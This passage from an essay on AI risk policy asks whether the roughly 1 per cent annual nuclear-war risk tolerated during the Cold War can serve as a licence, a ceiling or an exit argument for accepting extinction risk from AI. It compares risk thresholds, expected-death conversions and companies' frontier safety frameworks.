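|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The highest figure in the table is 1,500 times the lowest, although every assumption used is defensible. If a nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a one-off 10 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent to about 105 years of nuclear risk, rather than ten and a half.

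This arithmetic treats a disaster that kills ten times as many people as ten times as bad. Some regulators are stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch rule for nuclear plants, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. By that ratio, tolerating a 1 per cent annual risk of a war that kills a tenth of humanity would mean tolerating only a 0.01 per cent annual risk of extinction. The Dutch rule was not designed for disasters of this size, but it shows that converting by expected deaths is lenient.

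### Whether nuclear war could end humanity

The conversion also assumes that a nuclear war would leave survivors. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives, and he describes successive theories of how a war could kill everyone. People first worried about igniting the atmosphere, then about fallout, which drifts south and kills the last survivors in Australia in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957). In the 1970s they began to worry about the ozone layer, and later about nuclear winter. Scientists found that fallout was more limited than feared, and Scouras says that few of them consider nuclear winter an extinction threat. He suspects that some campaigners exaggerate because they expect people to care more about disarmament if the whole species is at stake.

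The earlier theories failed, which is a reason to be sceptical of the next one but does not prove it wrong. Scouras notes that fallout was an unforeseen danger when the bombs fell on Japan. Scientists did not publish the theory of nuclear winter until 1983, when the world's arsenals were close to their peak.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. His estimate covers not only extinction but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so his disagreement with Scouras is smaller than it looks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.074 per cent chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 0.55 per cent.

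We can also get a far lower estimate by multiplying three probabilities:

1. In January 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 29 per cent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. That is about 1.3 per cent a year.
2. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that such a war would put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to leave the world unable to grow enough food.
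3. Suppose the chance that a famine of this kind kills everyone is one in a million.

The result is about 5 in 10 billion a year, and Ord's figure is roughly 20,000 times higher. The last step is the weakest. Its guess of one in a million matches a typical mammal species' chance of extinction in an ordinary year, since such species last about a million years, but a global famine after a nuclear war would be much more dangerous. If there were even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true figure for this step was 1 per cent, the average estimate would be eleven times higher, though still far below Ord's.

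The dispute matters most to people who count future generations. Suppose extinction would prevent 800 billion future lives. If nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity but never caused extinction, a 1 per cent annual probability of war would equal only a 0.001 per cent annual chance of extinction in expected lives lost. If one nuclear war in a hundred did cause extinction, the equivalent figure would be 0.011 per cent, about eleven times as high.

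Even on Ord's estimate, the existential risk from nuclear war is only about 0.001 per cent a year, or 1 in 1,000 over a century. He puts the risk from AI over the century at about 1 in 10, a hundred times as high. The Cold War is therefore a poor precedent for an AI project with a 1 per cent annual chance of ending humanity. A defender of the argument can reply that tolerance depends on what people believed, and some people, including Bertrand Russell, thought that nuclear war might end the human race. But Russell did not tolerate that risk, since he concluded that the West should disarm, alone if necessary.

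### Adding one risk to another

The risk from AI would add to the risk of nuclear war rather than replace it. If each carried an independent 1 per cent annual probability of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1.99 per cent a year. Over 45 years it would be 60 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for nuclear war alone.

Anyone who uses 1 per cent as the limit of what a society will tolerate therefore has to say whether it applies to all such dangers together or to each technology separately. If it applies to all of them together, nuclear weapons already account for some of it, and engineered pandemics may account for more. If it applies to each separately, ten dangerous technologies could each meet the limit and together carry a 9.6 per cent annual risk, even though people who lived with one such danger had not thereby agreed to more.

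The same problem arises within AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers now measure "marginal risk", the difference in risk from a baseline, but they use different baselines. Suppose each new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk compared with the model before it. Each addition looks small, but after ten models the annual risk has risen by one percentage point.

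Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. They also warn against letting companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

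### How developers and regulators set limits

Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of limit on AI. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger, so they would use this threshold only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might require that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

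They consider risk thresholds the best in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone. A company or regulator would choose a risk threshold for a particular harm, work out how a model could cause that harm, and find the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. The annual risk of at least one success would rise by about 0.1 points. If the limit on that increase were 0.05 points, the developer would need safeguards that removed at least half of it before releasing the model.

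Regulators outside AI have chosen limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. Koessler and colleagues think that AI may need a cost-benefit comparison, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. They acknowledge that this is difficult. For example, shipping regulators estimated benefits from company revenues, but a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

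Governments and companies have begun to set thresholds for AI, but mostly without putting numbers on the risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in the ability to create biological weapons. Such phrases describe a real danger, but nobody can enforce them consistently without a number.

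Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to identify the large-scale risks from their models, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. Companies also have to describe and justify their criteria, and a near miss can oblige them to reassess their whole framework. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they have to do so in advance. This makes it harder to relax the limit when a profitable model fails to meet it, though it does not ensure that the original limit was strict enough.

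*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0 per cent on whether it expresses its risk tolerance fully in numbers, as a severity multiplied by a probability. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but those figures describe the severity of an event, not its probability.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed level of risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its thresholds are still capabilities, such as AI that at least doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic now also publishes reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the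 risks. These choices affect other companies too, because company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

No AI developer or regulator appears to have used the risk of nuclear war to set a limit for AI. Koessler and colleagues draw on nuclear power, aviation, shipping and space launches, where regulators had to approve an activity before it went ahead. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits they report range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war is at least 10,000 times higher than these limits, and the disaster would be far worse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions weapons as a source of ideas about intolerable risk, but its examples are the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines.

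### The figure as a licence

The most permissive use of the Cold War figure is to argue that if societies lived with a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, a developer may impose the same annual risk with AI.

For an AI system that could kill everyone, converting by expected deaths lowers the permitted risk from 1 per cent a year to about 0.1 per cent, and the Dutch ratio lowers it to 0.01 per cent. The existing nuclear risk uses up part of that total. Some of the original 1 per cent was also avoidable, and few voters knew enough about that part to have agreed to it. These corrections are rough, but they all lower the figure.

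A supporter of the licence could answer that AI offers much larger benefits than nuclear weapons did, and that larger benefits justify a larger risk. That may be true, but it is a different argument. It requires estimating the benefits of AI, asking who would receive them, and comparing them with the danger, which makes the Cold War figure unnecessary. If the benefits turn out to be too small to justify the risk, the fact that people lived with nuclear weapons does not change that.

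Consistency alone does not justify allowing a 1 per cent AI risk. Someone who finds it odd to forbid that risk while living with a 1 per cent nuclear risk could resolve the inconsistency by demanding a lower nuclear risk.

### The figure as a ceiling

It is more cautious to treat the Cold War figure as an upper limit. People reached that level of danger only under a serious threat from an armed rival, so a risk that nobody forces on them should be well below it.

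Industrial safety rules give some idea of how much lower the limit for AI should be. If AI had a 0.1 per cent annual chance of causing extinction, every person on Earth would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it each year. In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. By that standard, a 0.1 per cent annual chance of extinction is ten times too high, and a limit of 0.01 per cent would only just be low enough. This comparison doesn't take into account that everyone would die at once.

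Nobody can yet show that an advanced AI system meets a limit as strict as 1 in 10,000, and a company required to do so will be tempted to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step on the way to a disaster. A rough estimate may still show that a risk is too high. If credible estimates for a project run from 1 to 10 per cent, all of them exceed the limit, and nobody needs to settle which is right before deciding not to proceed.

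The ceiling is also open to abuse, because anyone who wants to exceed the limit for a chosen risk can claim to be under threat. American leaders believed in a missile gap that did not exist. Whether the threat is real also matters for Anthropic's 2026 policy, which says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. But Anthropic writes that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for. A threat that has not arrived may justify preparations, such as better safeguards and talks with competitors, but it does not yet justify the level of risk that a real one might.

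Even for a forced risk, the Cold War figure may be too high a limit, because part of the Cold War risk was avoidable. The figure is better understood as a level the danger may have reached than as one anybody found justified.

### AI as a way out of nuclear danger

Nuclear war risk can also be an argument for building AI quickly. If the annual probability of nuclear war never falls towards zero, one will eventually happen. Trade, prosperity and arms control seemed to be reducing the danger after the Cold War, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how easily that progress can reverse. A superintelligent system might design institutions that settle disputes better than human governments do, or make missile defence work. On this view, people who want to stop AI should propose another way out of the risk of nuclear war.

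*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a condition for testing this argument. Delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise.

Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that success would end nuclear risk for good. Waiting ten years would give safety researchers time to reduce the AI risk to *b*, but the world would face a nuclear risk of *r* a year in the meantime. Waiting is better if:

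(1 − *r*)^10 × (1 − *b*) > 0.9

| How nuclear war counts | Value of *r* | AI risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as extinction, at 1% a year | 1% | 0.5% |
| By expected deaths, if it kills a tenth of humanity | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Only if it ends civilisation for good, on Ord's estimate | 0.001% | 9.99% |

Someone who considers nuclear war as bad as extinction has a strong reason to hurry, because ten years of research would have to remove nearly all of the AI risk to be worth the wait. If we instead count expected deaths, the research would have to remove only about a tenth of that risk. For people who care mainly about humanity's survival, almost any improvement in AI safety would justify waiting.

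The calculation leaves out other effects of delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* mentions that a war or a build-up of powerful computer hardware during the delay could make AI more dangerous when it arrived. More computing power might let a developer move from a harmless system to an uncontrollable one very quickly. These possibilities favour building sooner, but they are hard to quantify.

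The main objection to the exit strategy is that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war before it lowers it, if it ever does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country which expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AGI has a reason to attack first. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, note that people often portray the race between the United States and China as existential, with the winner set to "rule the world". A government that believed this might take risks to stop its rival that it would never take over an ordinary dispute. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that automated research could advance military technology so quickly that some of the conditions now keeping the peace would disappear.

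Suppose the annual probability of nuclear war is 0.25 per cent, the median expert estimate in 2024, and that it rises to 1 per cent during a ten-year race to build AI. Those ten years would carry about as much risk as 40 years at the original level. Even if AI then ended nuclear risk, it would take another 30 years to offset the risk added by the race. Nobody knows how much the probability would rise, but the case for the exit strategy usually omits this added risk.

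AI might also reduce nuclear risk without anyone building superintelligence. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, proposes using AI to explore how crises escalate and which military postures leave more room for error, while people still make all decisions about nuclear weapons. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that countries could commit to sharing the power that AI brings, so that each has less reason to start a war over it.

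Countries could also reduce the danger of nuclear war in older ways, such as agreeing to keep their missile submarines away from each other's coasts. Such an agreement would be hard to negotiate and would need some means of checking compliance, but it would not involve taking a 10 per cent risk with human survival.
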